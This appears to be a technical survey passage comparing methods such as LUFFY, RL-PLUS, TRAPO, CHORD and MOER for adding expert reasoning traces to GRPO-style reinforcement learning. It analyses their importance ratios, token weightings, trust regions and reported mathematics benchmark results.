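Old rollouts help only if some of them succeeded, because GRPO gets no signal from a problem when every attempt at it failed. In *Reuse your FLOPs*, Setlur, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 mathematics problems that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model failed to solve in 512 attempts each. Performance on them improved only slowly with ordinary reinforcement learning, even with 64 attempts per problem instead of 8. If a model succeeds once in 10,000 attempts, a group of 64 contains a success only 0.6% of the time.

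LUFFY (Yan et al., 2025) adds a correct expert trace to each group of the model's own rollouts and trains on them together. This guarantees at least one success in every group.

### One expert among eight responses

LUFFY changes GRPO as follows:

1. Sample seven responses from the current model and add a correct solution by DeepSeek-R1 as the eighth.
2. Subtract the average reward of all eight from each reward to get the advantages.
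3. Use the ordinary importance ratio for the model's own tokens. For the expert's tokens, set the denominator to 1, so that the ratio is just the current model's probability.
4. Leave out the clip for the expert's tokens.
5. Pass the expert's ratios through a shaping function that gives unlikely tokens more weight.

Yan and colleagues don't divide by the standard deviation. If the model's seven attempts all fail and the expert succeeds, the average reward is 0.125, so each failure has an advantage of −0.125 and the expert trace has an advantage of +0.875. If the eighth response had been another failed attempt by the model, all eight advantages would be zero.

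The expert trace has less influence as the model improves. If k of the model's seven attempts succeed, the trace's advantage is (7 − k)/8, which is 0.5 for three successes and zero for seven.

On a problem the model always fails, its own responses all have the same advantage. A constant advantage has no effect on average, so these responses add little besides noise, and the model learns almost entirely from the expert.

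LUFFY violates the improvement theorem's first two premises even before the update changes the policy, because both the states and the advantage of +0.875 depend on R1's text. An early step in that text gets +0.875 even if the model would still fail when continuing from there.

### The choice of denominator

In preliminary experiments, Yan and colleagues found that performance dropped sharply without an importance ratio for the expert's tokens. The ratio's denominator could be either the expert's probability or the old policy's, but both choices cause problems.

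The expert's probability is the correct denominator for the ratio, but developers usually have only the expert's text. Even if they knew the probability, a clip centred on 1 wouldn't keep the model close to its current policy. If R1 gave a token a probability of 0.8 and the model gives it 0.001, the ratio is 0.00125. It doesn't reach the upper limit of 1.2 until the model's probability is 0.96, so the clip would let the token become 960 times as likely in one batch.

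With the denominator set to 1, the clip would have no effect on LUFFY's expert traces. The traces are all correct, so their advantages are never negative and only the clip's upper limit could matter. That limit is above 1, and the ratio can't exceed 1 because it is now just the policy's probability for the token. Yan and colleagues give a different reason for omitting the clip, saying it would be imbalanced.

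With the old policy in the denominator, every ratio starts at 1 and the clip works again, but it is far too strict for unfamiliar tokens. If a token has probability 0.001, the clip removes the incentive to raise it beyond 0.0012, a 20% increase. At that rate, the token needs 35 rounds to reach 0.5. LUFFY trains for 500 steps of 128 problems each, drawn from about 45,000, so it sees each trace only once or twice. The model would have to learn the token mostly from similar passages in other traces.

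| Denominator | Starting ratio | Probability at which the clip stops the rise |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's true probability, 0.8 | 0.00125 | 0.96 |
| 1, as in LUFFY | 0.001 | Never |
| Old policy's probability, 0.001 | 1 | 0.0012 |

*Step-GUI Technical Report* (2025), which describes a model that operates graphical interfaces, reduces the same problem for rare tokens in the model's own rollouts. It keeps a scaled-down gradient for tokens outside the clip range.

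Using the old policy also means treating the expert's text as if the model had written it. *SuperRL* (2025) describes a variant of GRPO that adds expert traces this way, with no ratio for the expert's tokens. Training alternated between pushing the policy towards expert solutions it couldn't reach and reinforcing its own poor behaviour, and the KL divergence rose.

*RL-PLUS* (Dong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested both denominators on a 7-billion-parameter model. Across six mathematics benchmarks, the model averaged 41.7% with the old policy in the denominator and 44.6% with the expert policy. GRPO without expert traces averaged 45.5%, so both ways of adding the traces lowered the average.

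### The shaping function

With an importance-ratio denominator of 1 and no shaping, the objective weights the gradient of each expert token's log-probability by the token's current probability, whereas SFT weights every token by 1. Tokens with low probability under the model, which it most needs to learn, therefore get almost no weight.

LUFFY replaces the ratio x with

f(x) = x / (x + 0.1).

The slope of this function, 0.1 / (x + 0.1)², multiplies the gradient. It is about 10 when x is close to zero and 0.08 when x is 1. The function therefore increases the gradient for tokens with a probability below about 0.22 and reduces it for more probable ones.

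The next table shows the push on a token's logit (the raw score the model converts into a probability) for an advantage of 1.

| Current probability | SFT | Expert trace without shaping | LUFFY |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.010 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.082 |
| 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.225 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.069 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.009 |

Yan and colleagues introduced shaping because of entropy collapse. When they added expert traces without shaping, entropy, which measures how varied the model's choices of next token are, fell much faster than in on-policy training. They argue that the model reinforced the expert tokens it already favoured and ignored the rest. The table fits this explanation, since without shaping a token with probability 0.5 gets 250 times the push of a token with probability 0.001. Accuracy without shaping rose quickly at first but ended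 no higher than with on-policy training.

With shaping, entropy stayed higher than in on-policy training, where it fell almost to zero after about 200 steps. But even with shaping, the gradient on very rare tokens is weak. For a token with a probability of 0.001, it is a hundredth of the SFT gradient.

Others have since used the function for different data. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (2026) applies it to answers that a driving model has improved after receiving feedback. The model then trains on these answers without seeing the feedback, so it assigns them a very low probability, much as it would an expert's text.

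### What holds the expert tokens back

LUFFY has no clip on expert tokens and no penalty for distance from a reference model. The main run also removed the clip on the model's own tokens, so it had no trust region of any kind. Several weaker restraints remain:

- The shaped push on a logit never exceeds about 0.23 times the advantage, and it approaches zero as the token's probability approaches 0 or 1.
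- The expert's advantage falls as the model starts to solve the problem itself.
- The learning rate is one millionth, and the trainer makes only two updates per batch.
- A small bonus for entropy discourages the model from becoming too certain.

These restraints limit the strength of an update, but none of them measures how far the policy has moved. A token with probability 0.1 gets nearly the strongest update possible, and nothing in the objective stops its probability from rising past 0.12 or even past 0.5. Trust-region SFT, discussed in the next section, restrains unlikely expert tokens more directly.

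Yan and colleagues removed the on-policy clip because it was active more often than in ordinary training, and they thought it was limiting what the model could learn from the expert. Removing it is less risky with two updates per batch than with many, since the clip never affects the first update. The clip can be essential when the data is staler. In *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on off-policy rollouts did equally well with and without importance weights, but training collapsed when both the weights and the clip were removed.

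### A convergence theorem is not an improvement guarantee

The Yan and colleagues paper describes the version of LUFFY without shaping as having a theoretically guaranteed convergence rate. The theorem says that after K updates, with a suitable step size,

smallest expected squared gradient so far ≤ σ × √( 2L(J* − J₀) × w_max / (K × w_min) ).

J₀ and J* are the starting and best possible values of the objective, L limits how quickly the objective's gradient can change, and σ limits the size of individual gradients. The importance weights must lie between w_min and w_max.

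The formula shows that the gradient becomes small at some point during training, but a small gradient doesn't imply good performance. Developers want expert traces for exactly those problems that the model fails on every attempt. On these problems, the expected reward and its gradient are both zero, so the model meets the theorem's conclusion before training starts.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee that each new policy improves on the previous one, so performance can fall during training. LUFFY's training reward dipped early on, while the model was adjusting to the expert's style, but later exceeded the reward from on-policy training.

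The theorem also requires limits on the weights, but LUFFY doesn't clip them, and with a denominator of 1 they can be arbitrarily close to zero. If the smallest weight is 0.001 and the largest is 1, the bound is 32 times as large as it would be with equal weights.

The proof also assumes that the weighted gradients point, on average, in the direction of the true gradient. A denominator of 1 implies that the expert gives each of its tokens a probability of 1. Such an expert can write only one response per prompt, and no weighting of that response can recover the model's expected reward over all the other responses. Yan and colleagues nevertheless say that a denominator of 1 preserves the guarantee.

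A separate argument, that shaping reduces the variance of the weights, has a similar problem. It relies on the ratios averaging 1. With a denominator of 1, that happens only if the model already assigns probability 1 to every expert token.

### LUFFY's results in 2025

The main experiments used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters. These are the average scores, in percent, from the first version of the paper:

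| Method | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20.7 | 15.4 |
| Best earlier RL model | 42.6 | 51.6 |
| SFT on the expert traces | 47.6 | 47.5 |
| On-policy RL | 44.8 | 57.3 |
| LUFFY | 49.6 | 57.8 |

Yan and colleagues emphasise gains of 7.0 points in mathematics and 6.2 in other subjects, but these are measured against models that other groups trained on different data. A fairer comparison is with their own on-policy run, which LUFFY beat by 4.8 points in mathematics and only 0.5 in other subjects. LUFFY led SFT by 2.0 points in mathematics, though later corrections to the fine-tuning baselines affect that comparison.

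A revised version from the same year raised LUFFY's mathematics score to 50.1%. Both versions tested the parts separately:

| Training | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| On-policy RL | 44.8 | 45.5 |
| On-policy RL with shaping | 42.3 | 42.0 |
| On-policy RL without the clip | 45.1 | 44.9 |
| Expert traces without shaping | 43.2 | 44.4 |
| Expert traces with shaping | 48.7 | 47.8 |
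| Expert traces with shaping, no on-policy clip | 49.6 | 50.1 |

In both versions, expert traces alone did slightly worse than no expert traces. Shaping accounts for most of LUFFY's improvement, and it helps only when the expert traces are present. Removing the on-policy clip added 0.9 points in one version and 2.3 in the other, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Yan and colleagues also tried five values for the constant in the shaping function and chose 0.1, which had the best score, 50.1%. This may make the final result look slightly better than it would on new problems.

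The revised version also reports results for other models. On a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, LUFFY scored 38.0%, compared with 31.9% for SFT and 30.0% for on-policy RL. On Llama 3.1 8B, it scored 13.2%, compared with 5.9% for SFT and 9.6% for on-policy RL, but this was still below the 17.1% scored by Meta's own instruction-tuned version. The Llama runs used only problems that R1 had solved in under 2,000 tokens, because on-policy RL failed on harder sets.

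To gauge imitation, Yan and colleagues measured the overlap with R1's wording on 1,000 held-out problems using BLEU, a score from 0 to 100. SFT scored 57.5, LUFFY 44.8 and on-policy RL 8.8. They call LUFFY's imitation selective, which fits its much shorter answers (2,832 tokens against 4,646 for SFT), but its BLEU score is much closer to that of SFT than to that of on-policy RL. *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise found that LUFFY often reproduced superficial habits such as saying "wait" and "okay", although it picked up useful ones such as verifying results.

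### RL-PLUS: averaging the two denominators

RL-PLUS uses the same 45,000 problems and also replaces one of eight rollouts with an expert trace. Its ratio for expert tokens has the average of the two candidate probabilities in the denominator:

r = 2π / (π_expert + π_old).

This is the balance heuristic that Montenegro and colleagues tested on simulated robots. If the expert gives a token a probability of 0.8 and the old policy gives it 0.001, the ratio starts at 0.0025. Including the old policy keeps the ratio from becoming very large.

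The expert's probability is still unknown, so Dong and colleagues estimate it as the average of the old policy and a uniform distribution, which treats all options as equally likely. In a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the uniform probability is about 0.000007. Applying this token by token gives an estimate of about 0.0005 for the example instead of 0.8, and the ratio starts at 1.33 instead of 0.0025.

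The estimate contains no information about the expert. For all but the rarest tokens, it makes the RL-PLUS ratio almost exactly 4/3 times the ordinary ratio to the old policy. In effect, Dong and colleagues use the old policy as the denominator. They also omit the clip, which they say would suppress the most informative tokens.

A second change multiplies each expert token's advantage by (1 − π)^γ, where γ is a positive constant. This reduces the weight of tokens that already have high probability under the model. A token with probability 0.001 keeps nearly its full weight of 1.33. LUFFY's coefficient for the same token is 0.0098, so for equal advantages RL-PLUS weights it about 135 times as heavily.

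This may explain why the two groups saw opposite problems before applying their corrections. Yan and colleagues weighted tokens by their current probability, and entropy collapsed. Dong and colleagues report that adding external data directly made entropy explode and the model's output become chaotic, as one might expect when training pushes strongly towards many unlikely tokens. With RL-PLUS, entropy neither exploded nor fell to zero.

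RL-PLUS averaged 53.4% on the six mathematics benchmarks, 3.3 points more than LUFFY's revised score. On Llama 3.1 8B, it reached 29.1%, while GRPO stayed at the base model's 17.2%. But the comparison with LUFFY isn't exact. Dong and colleagues probably copied the LUFFY and GRPO scores from the revised LUFFY paper, since they match on every benchmark. They also sampled answers at a temperature of 1, while Yan and colleagues used 0.6, which makes a model's choices less random.

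The evidence doesn't establish that the averaged denominator is responsible for the gain. Without the extra weight on unlikely tokens, RL-PLUS still scored 50.9%, more than 9 points above the variant with the old policy in the denominator. Yet the two ratios differ by little more than a constant factor of 4/3. If the weaker variant kept the clip, its absence from RL-PLUS may explain the gap. The paper also reports a score of 45.5% without the averaged ratio, but that row matches plain GRPO's scores on all six benchmarks, so it seems to show the effect of removing the expert data altogether.

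### REGEN: recording the denominator in advance

The expert's probabilities are unknown only if nobody saved them. In *REGEN*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained three specialists with GRPO, for mathematics, programming and following instructions, and kept the roughly 800,000 responses that the specialists generated during training. They saved each response with its reward and its total log-probability under the policy that generated it. A new student model then learned all three subjects from these records without generating any text.

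REGEN applies no importance weight to successful responses, so the student imitates them as in SFT, with the update scaled by the advantage. It weights each failed response by the importance ratio for the whole response, capped at 1.

Suppose a failed response had a log-probability of −200 when a specialist wrote it. If its log-probability under the student is −205, its weight is e^−5, or 0.007, so a mistake the student is unlikely to make has little effect on training. If the log-probability is −198, the ratio is 7.4 and the cap reduces it to 1. As training makes a mistake less likely, its weight shrinks, which prevents the student from lowering the probability of the same response indefinitely. Nothing similar limits the updates on successful responses, and REGEN has no trust region around the current student.

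The trainer also selects equal numbers of successes and failures for each problem, which leaves 140,000 responses. With pass-or-fail rewards, every success then has an advantage of +1 and every failure has an advantage of −1. These values compare responses from many policies, so they aren't the advantages of any single policy.

The student and the specialists all started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model. The student averaged 68.2% over five benchmarks with REGEN, compared with 60.7% before training and 65.2% after imitating the finished specialists. A method that takes more compute, in which the student writes its own responses and the specialists grade every token, reached 68.8%. REGEN processed training text about five times as fast as that method, not counting the training of the specialists, which both methods need.

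Chen and colleagues also trained on the same balanced records with GRPO's usual two-sided clip, and the average fell to 63.7%. They attribute this to the clip discarding most responses from distant policies. But plain SFT on successful responses alone scored 67.2%, so REGEN's treatment of failures added at most one point. Since the recorded probabilities affect only the failures, most of the benefit came from the recycled successes.

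This test is also easier than learning from R1, because the student and the specialists began as the same model. In a harder test with a 0.5-billion-parameter student, REGEN still averaged 49.4%, compared with 44.2% for imitation and 49.8% for the more compute-intensive method. But REGEN can't supply probabilities for expert solutions already published as plain text. For those, a developer must still choose an artificial denominator or have a model rewrite the solution in words it would be likely to use.

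## Limiting the pull of unlikely expert tokens

A developer who adds expert traces to reinforcement learning has to decide how strongly the model should learn from tokens to which it assigns low probability. These tokens have almost no influence under LUFFY's unshaped ratio, while under SFT they have the most. *Trust-Region Adaptive Policy Optimization* (Su, Guan and colleagues, 2025) introduces TRAPO, a method that aims for a level of influence between the two. TRAPO gives the model the opening of an expert trace and lets it write the rest. The model learns from its own part by GRPO and from the expert's part by a modified imitation loss called trust-region SFT.

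### The gradient of plain SFT

The SFT loss on a token with probability p is −ln p, and its gradient is

−(1/p) × (gradient of p).

SFT therefore weights the gradient of a token's probability by 1/p, which is 2 for a token with probability 0.5 and 1,000 for one with probability 0.001. Su and colleagues argue that these large weights push the model into a bad intermediate state before it has learned to imitate the expert.

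The TRAPO paper illustrates this with a toy experiment. The expert is a mixture of three bell curves, and the model, a mixture of two, learns to match it with the SFT loss. During training, the model spreads probability into the gaps between the peaks, where neither the expert nor the original model put any, but corrects this by step 1,000. In a language model, the gaps would correspond to text that neither model would normally write, such as endless repetition. A model that finishes SFT before reinforcement learning begins has time to recover. In TRAPO, the model writes its next rollouts straight after each imitation update, so any damage affects them.

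The toy experiment is only an analogy. A bell curve has to cross the gap to reach a distant peak, but a language model can raise a token's probability directly. Raising that token's logit lowers the probability of every other token in the same context, so any spreading would have to come from parameters that many contexts share.

SFT's gradients are also smaller than the 1/p weight suggests, because the gradient of p shrinks along with p. As a result, the gradient with respect to a token's logit never exceeds 1 and is almost the same for every unlikely token.

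### Trust-region SFT

Trust-region SFT replaces the weight 1/p with

1 / max(p, α),

where α is 0.1. Tokens with a probability of at least 0.1 keep their SFT weight, and for all others the weight is 10. The corresponding loss is −ln p down to 0.1 and a straight line below that. It reaches 3.3 at p = 0, where the ordinary SFT loss is infinite. The push on the logit of a token with probability 0.001 falls from 0.999 to 0.010.

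The cap also changes what the model would learn with unlimited training. Suppose the expert chooses among four tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3, 0.08 and 0.02. SFT's optimum copies these probabilities. Trust-region SFT keeps only the tokens whose expert probability exceeds α × λ, where λ is the total expert probability of the kept tokens. It then divides their probabilities by λ. With α = 0.1, λ is 0.9 and the cutoff is 0.09, so the probabilities become 0.667, 0.333, 0 and 0.

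The third token's probability falls to zero because the capped loss limits the benefit of raising it. Moving a small amount of probability to the third token lowers the loss by 0.08/0.1 = 0.8 per unit, but taking that amount from the first token raises the loss by 0.6/0.667 = 0.9 per unit. Under SFT, the benefit per unit would grow without limit as the third token's probability approached zero, so that probability would always stay above zero.

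A suitable λ doesn't always exist, although Su and colleagues say it does. For example, two tokens might have expert probabilities of 0.905 and 0.095. If the model keeps both, λ is 1 and the cutoff of 0.1 excludes the second. If it keeps only the first, the cutoff falls to 0.0905 and the second qualifies again. The true optimum gives the second token a probability of about 0.047, so trust-region SFT can make a borderline token less likely instead of removing it.

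A more practical limitation is that the expert's probabilities are not available during training. TRAPO has two DeepSeek-R1 traces per problem, and once their wording diverges, each context has only one example of the expert's next token. The loss in that context is lowest when the model gives that token a probability of 1. The model will drop the expert's rare choices only if it generalises across similar contexts.

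### How the weights compare

The following table gives the weight on the gradient of p, before any advantage factor.

| Current probability | SFT | Trust-region SFT | LUFFY's shaping | Unshaped ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 10 | 9.8 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 10 | 8.3 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0.28 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.10 | 1 |

Trust-region SFT and LUFFY give very unlikely tokens almost the same weight, although Yan and colleagues added shaping in LUFFY to strengthen the pull of those tokens and Su and colleagues added the cap in trust-region SFT to weaken it. For tokens that are already plausible under the model, trust-region SFT's weight is larger, at 4 times LUFFY's for a probability of 0.1, 7 times for 0.5 and 11 times for 0.9. LUFFY also multiplies its weight by the expert's advantage, which falls as the model improves, while trust-region SFT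 has no such factor.

The last column also describes dynamic fine-tuning, a variant of SFT from *On the Generalization of SFT* (2025). It multiplies each token's SFT loss by p, treated as a constant, which cancels the 1/p.

### Choosing how much of the trace to show

TRAPO makes eight attempts at each problem and gives more help if the early ones fail:

1. The model makes four attempts without help.
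2. If the average reward so far is below 0.5, the next two attempts begin with the first 20% of an expert trace.
3. If the average over those six is below 0.7, the seventh attempt begins with the first 50%.
4. If the average over those seven is below 0.9, the eighth uses the whole trace.

When the average is above the threshold, the model makes those attempts without help. The program cuts each prefix at the end of a reasoning step. It then adds the trust-region SFT gradient from the expert's tokens to the GRPO gradient from the model's own tokens.

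The model imitates a complete expert trace unless all of its first seven attempts succeed, because six successes give an average of 0.857, which is below the last threshold of 0.9. Even so, unguided attempts outnumbered guided ones throughout training, and the number of guided attempts fell steadily.

Su and colleagues tested variants of this schedule in runs of 100 steps, scored on six mathematics benchmarks. The standard schedule averaged 39.4%. Giving the first four attempts, which are normally unguided, a 10% prefix cut the average to 34.1%. Stopping at 70% of the trace instead of 100% gave 37.6%. Changing the two middle lengths made almost no difference. The unguided attempts probably matter so much because the benchmarks provide no expert text.

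Running the attempts in stages takes more time. TRAPO used 712 GPU-hours, compared with 648 for LUFFY and 544 for GRPO.

### Which part of TRAPO helps

The main ablation used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, LUFFY's base model, and five mathematics benchmarks:

| Training | Average score (%) |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 50.4 |
| GRPO with adaptive prefixes | 52.7 |
| The same, with plain SFT loss on the prefixes | 32.3 |
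| The same, with LUFFY's loss on the prefixes | 53.6 |
| The same, with trust-region SFT on the prefixes | 56.6 |

Prefixes helped a little even when the model only continued from them and didn't learn to imitate them. Adding the plain SFT loss then cost 20 points. SFT alone on the same traces scored 50.3%, so imitation isn't harmful in itself, and the damage came from combining it with reinforcement learning. (Even that score may be too low, because Su and colleagues ran SFT in OpenRLHF, one of the programs in which Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found bugs that weakened SFT baselines.)

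Probability spreading into bad regions could explain the collapse, but so could a simpler cause, an SFT gradient that was too large relative to GRPO's. Multiplying the whole SFT loss by a small constant would have helped to distinguish between them, but the ablation doesn't include that test.

The ablation probably overstates trust-region SFT's advantage over LUFFY. With adaptive prefixes, LUFFY's loss scored 3.0 points lower than trust-region SFT, but the complete LUFFY method scored 55.5% in the same study, 1.1 points below TRAPO. LUFFY's loss seems to work better with LUFFY's own training scheme than with TRAPO's. Each figure is a single score without a margin of error, and LUFFY did slightly better than TRAPO on one of the five benchmarks, AIME 2024.

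Su and colleagues also tried six values of α from 0 to 1. At 0, trust-region SFT is plain SFT, and at 1 every token has a weight of 1, as in dynamic fine-tuning. The best value was 0.1. They appear to have compared the values on the same five benchmarks as the main results, so those results may slightly overstate TRAPO's performance.

### Is it a trust region?

In TRPO, a trust region is a set of policies close to the old one. Trust-region SFT uses the term for the set of tokens whose probability under the model is at least 0.1, a definition that does not involve the old policy.

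Suppose the expert usually picks a token that the model gives a probability of 0.001. PPO's clip would remove the incentive to raise that probability beyond 0.0012 in one batch. Trust-region SFT's push on the token's logit starts at only 0.010 but grows to 0.90 as the token's probability rises to 0.1. The restraint therefore weakens as the policy moves, whereas a trust region's should get stronger. The optimum doesn't depend on the starting policy either. If the expert's probabilities are those of the four-token example and the unlikely token is the first, its probability ends at 0.667 whatever its starting value.

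TRPO's improvement guarantee doesn't apply here, because the imitation loss uses states from the expert and contains no advantages, and nothing bounds the distance between successive policies. Any clipping in the GRPO part of the update applies only to tokens the model generated itself.

Experiments with dynamic fine-tuning confirm that capping the weights doesn't limit how far a model moves from its starting point. Dynamic fine-tuning gives unlikely tokens a tenth of the weight that trust-region SFT does. Yet Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found that it moved a model far from its starting point, as measured by KL divergence, during training on medical questions. With 10,000 examples, the model's average score on three medical benchmarks fell from 31.4% to 29.2%. Adding a small penalty for KL divergence from the starting model raised the score to 42.0%.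 The penalty mattered less in mathematics, where it added 1.0 point with 10,000 examples and subtracted 0.5 with 30,000. Like other penalties for moving away from a reference model, this one isn't a trust region in TRPO's sense.

*Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (PSFT; Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the original idea. It applies PPO's clip to expert tokens, with the recent policy in the denominator and an advantage of 1. On the first step, an unlikely token has the same weight as in SFT, 1/p. Once the token's probability has risen by 28%, its gradient is zero until the trainer updates the policy in the denominator. Trust-region SFT instead weakens the pull from the first step but never stops it.

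A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 47.0% on mathematics after PSFT and 48.0% after SFT. On other subjects, it scored 59.9% before training, 57.9% after SFT and 61.3% after PSFT. After a further stage of reinforcement learning, the model that began with PSFT led by 0.9 points in mathematics and 4.2 points in other subjects. These results suggest that limiting each step preserves existing skills. They don't extend TRPO's guarantee to expert data, and Zhu, Xie and colleagues describe the clip as mainly a regulariser and say that PSFT isn't a policy-gradient method.

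### CHORD's weighting

CHORD, which Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced in *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts*, restrains expert tokens more than TRAPO does. Its loss is

(1 − µ) × GRPO loss + µ × weighted SFT loss,

where the weighting multiplies each token's SFT loss by p(1 − p). The weight on the gradient of p is then 1 − p, which is 0.999 at a probability of 0.001, 0.5 at 0.5 and 0.1 at 0.9. These values are between a quarter and a tenth of trust-region SFT's, or slightly less, even before the coefficient µ, usually 0.1, shrinks them further.

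Zhang, Xie and colleagues chose this weighting after comparing two simpler ways of adding expert traces. Entropy rose sharply when they used no importance ratio and collapsed when they used a ratio with a denominator of 1. The developers of RL-PLUS and LUFFY had reported these problems separately, and finding both in one set-up supports the view that the way expert tokens are weighted causes them. The factor p prevents the rise by limiting the influence of unlikely tokens, and 1 − p prevents the collapse by limiting the influence of tokens the model already favours.

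They also ran the test missing from TRAPO's ablation, but on a different model. With a plain SFT loss and µ fixed at 0.02, the model did better than with µ at 0.1 or 0.5, but not clearly better than with reinforcement learning alone. Giving the SFT loss less weight therefore reduces the harm but adds little benefit. Lowering µ gradually from 0.9 to 0.05 worked much better, so the timing of imitation matters as well as its strength.

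A further experiment compared several weightings. The mathematics runs used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the tool-use runs a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. All scores are percentages:

| Factor on the SFT loss | AMC | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No expert data | 55.0 | 12.6 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| p(1 − p), as in CHORD | 59.7 | 14.0 | 14.2 | 78.5 |
| 1 for the 5% of tokens with the highest entropy, 0 for the rest | 58.8 | 17.2 | 13.8 | 77.8 |
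| p, clipped above 0.4 | 55.0 | 13.9 | 12.0 | 75.9 |
| (1 − p)^γ, known as focal loss | 34.4 | 3.8 | 4.2 | 73.4 |

Focal loss is the most informative case because it gives very unlikely tokens almost the same weight as SFT does and reduces the weight of likely ones. Its failure therefore suggests that the unlikely tokens cause the damage.

RL-PLUS is a counterexample, however, because it applies the same factor to expert tokens and its reported score is still higher than LUFFY's. This may be because RL-PLUS also scales these updates by the expert's advantage, so they shrink as the model improves, but no experiment here tests that explanation.

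In the main comparison, CHORD scored 62.5% on AMC, against 52.8% for LUFFY and 52.1% for GRPO. Its answers averaged 2,444 tokens, much closer to GRPO's 1,423 than to the expert's 6,132, so the model didn't simply adopt R1's long-winded style. The ranking may not hold for the models used to develop LUFFY and TRAPO. CHORD started from a model already trained to follow instructions, and it isn't designed for base models, as *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. In that paper's test on a 0.6-billion-parameter base model, CHORD solved slightly more logic problems than SFT on the first attempt (11.4% against 10.0%) but fewer within eight attempts (31.3% against 40.0%).

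### When unlikely tokens are worth learning

Whether a trainer should restrain unlikely tokens depends on how much the model already knows. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) compared losses for SFT without reinforcement learning in several subjects. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 22.7% with the ordinary loss and 38.2% when the trainer ignored every token with a probability below 0.2. This rule is stricter than TRAPO's because it gives those tokens no weight. Before training, the model gave the tokens in the mathematics solutions an average probability of 0.81, so most of the unlikely ones may have been choices of wording.

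On medical questions, where the average token probability was about 0.5, the ordinary loss did about as well as one that weights every token's probability gradient equally. On puzzles with letters drawn in text characters, the average was about 0.01 and the ordinary loss did clearly better. Nearly every token in these puzzles was unlikely, including those most important to learn.

At a probability of 0.01, trust-region SFT cuts the SFT weight from 100 to 10, and CHORD cuts it to about 1. Both methods could therefore slow learning most in subjects that are new to the model, where its own attempts are also least likely to succeed. Su and colleagues trained TRAPO only on mathematics and with Qwen models, so we can't tell from their results how much learning would slow.

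## Bringing expert guidance closer to the model's own output

LUFFY, TRAPO and CHORD mostly keep the expert's wording and adjust how strongly the model learns from each token. A trainer can instead change the text so that fewer of its tokens are unlikely under the model. The model can finish a solution that the expert started, restate the expert's solution, or write its own with help in the prompt. The expert can also supply only a few tokens of a response and let the model write the rest.

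### Continuing from an expert's prefix

If a trainer gives the model the first half of an expert trace, the current policy writes the second half, so the importance ratios of the tokens in that half start at 1 and the clip works normally. If the trainer also compares several continuations of the same prefix, it estimates the current policy's own advantages, which restores the second premise of the improvement guarantee apart from sampling error. But every state still includes the expert's prefix, so the guarantee covers how well the model continues from such prefixes, not how well it answers from the prompt alone.

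An update can raise the success rate from expert prefixes while lowering the success rate from the prompt alone. In the two-token example, a response earns 1 if its tokens differ, and the policy picks A for each token with probability 0.4. If every prefix is an A, the policy succeeds 60% of the time. Lowering the probability of A to 0.35 raises that to 65%, but the success rate from the prompt falls from 48% to 45.5%. If the probability of A falls to zero, the policy completes every prefix correctly but never earns a reward without one, because it always writes BB.

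Many methods also group the guided attempt with unaided ones, which distorts its advantage. Suppose seven unaided attempts fail and one continuation from a supplied prefix succeeds. The continuation gets an advantage of +0.875, like the expert trace in LUFFY. But if the model succeeds from that prefix 90% of the time, this continuation was only 0.1 better than the model's average from that point, and most of the credit belongs to the prefix.

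Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *MOER*, treat the continuations as off-policy for related reasons. Their method works as follows:

1. Sample ordinary rollouts from the prompt.
2. Give the model the opening of a DeepSeek-R1 trace and let it complete the solution. For the first 50 training steps the opening is the expert's whole chain of thought, and it then shrinks gradually to 10%.
3. Check the answer. If it is wrong, replace the attempt with the full expert trace. This "selective rollback" needs no extra generation.
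4. Train on the unaided rollouts with GRPO and its clip. Train on the prefix and the continuation with trust-region SFT, multiplied by the advantage and by 0.2.

The model gave a substantially lower average probability to the tokens in its continuations than to those in its unaided rollouts. The rollback adds a bias of its own because it keeps only successful continuations.

These are the average scores, in percent, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

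| Training | Six mathematics benchmarks | Three benchmarks in other subjects |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 | 57.3 |
| LUFFY | 48.4 | 57.3 |
| Full expert traces with MOER's losses | 48.6 | 58.3 |
| Prefixes without rollback | 46.2 | 58.3 |
| Prefixes with rollback, continuations treated as on-policy | 48.9 | 58.7 |
| MOER | 49.1 | 59.0 |

The rollback matters most, because training collapsed without it. The 46.2% for that run comes from the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy. Treating continuations as off-policy added only 0.2 points in mathematics, which is too little to establish a benefit from single scores, but without this treatment responses grew excessively long late in training.

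MOER also restores the clip on the model's own tokens, which LUFFY omits. When Zhong and colleagues made four updates per batch instead of two, LUFFY collapsed midway while MOER remained stable. Removing the clip from MOER made it unstable too, so the clip probably explains at least part of the difference.

Prefix-RFT, an earlier method without a rollback, cuts each expert trace at a random point and has the model continue from there. It trains the model on that continuation with the clipped objective, whether or not the continuation succeeds. It also applies an imitation loss to the 20% of prefix tokens where the model is most uncertain. In Zhong and colleagues' rerun, Prefix-RFT scored 44.3%, slightly below GRPO. They argue that without correct continuations it becomes plain GRPO.

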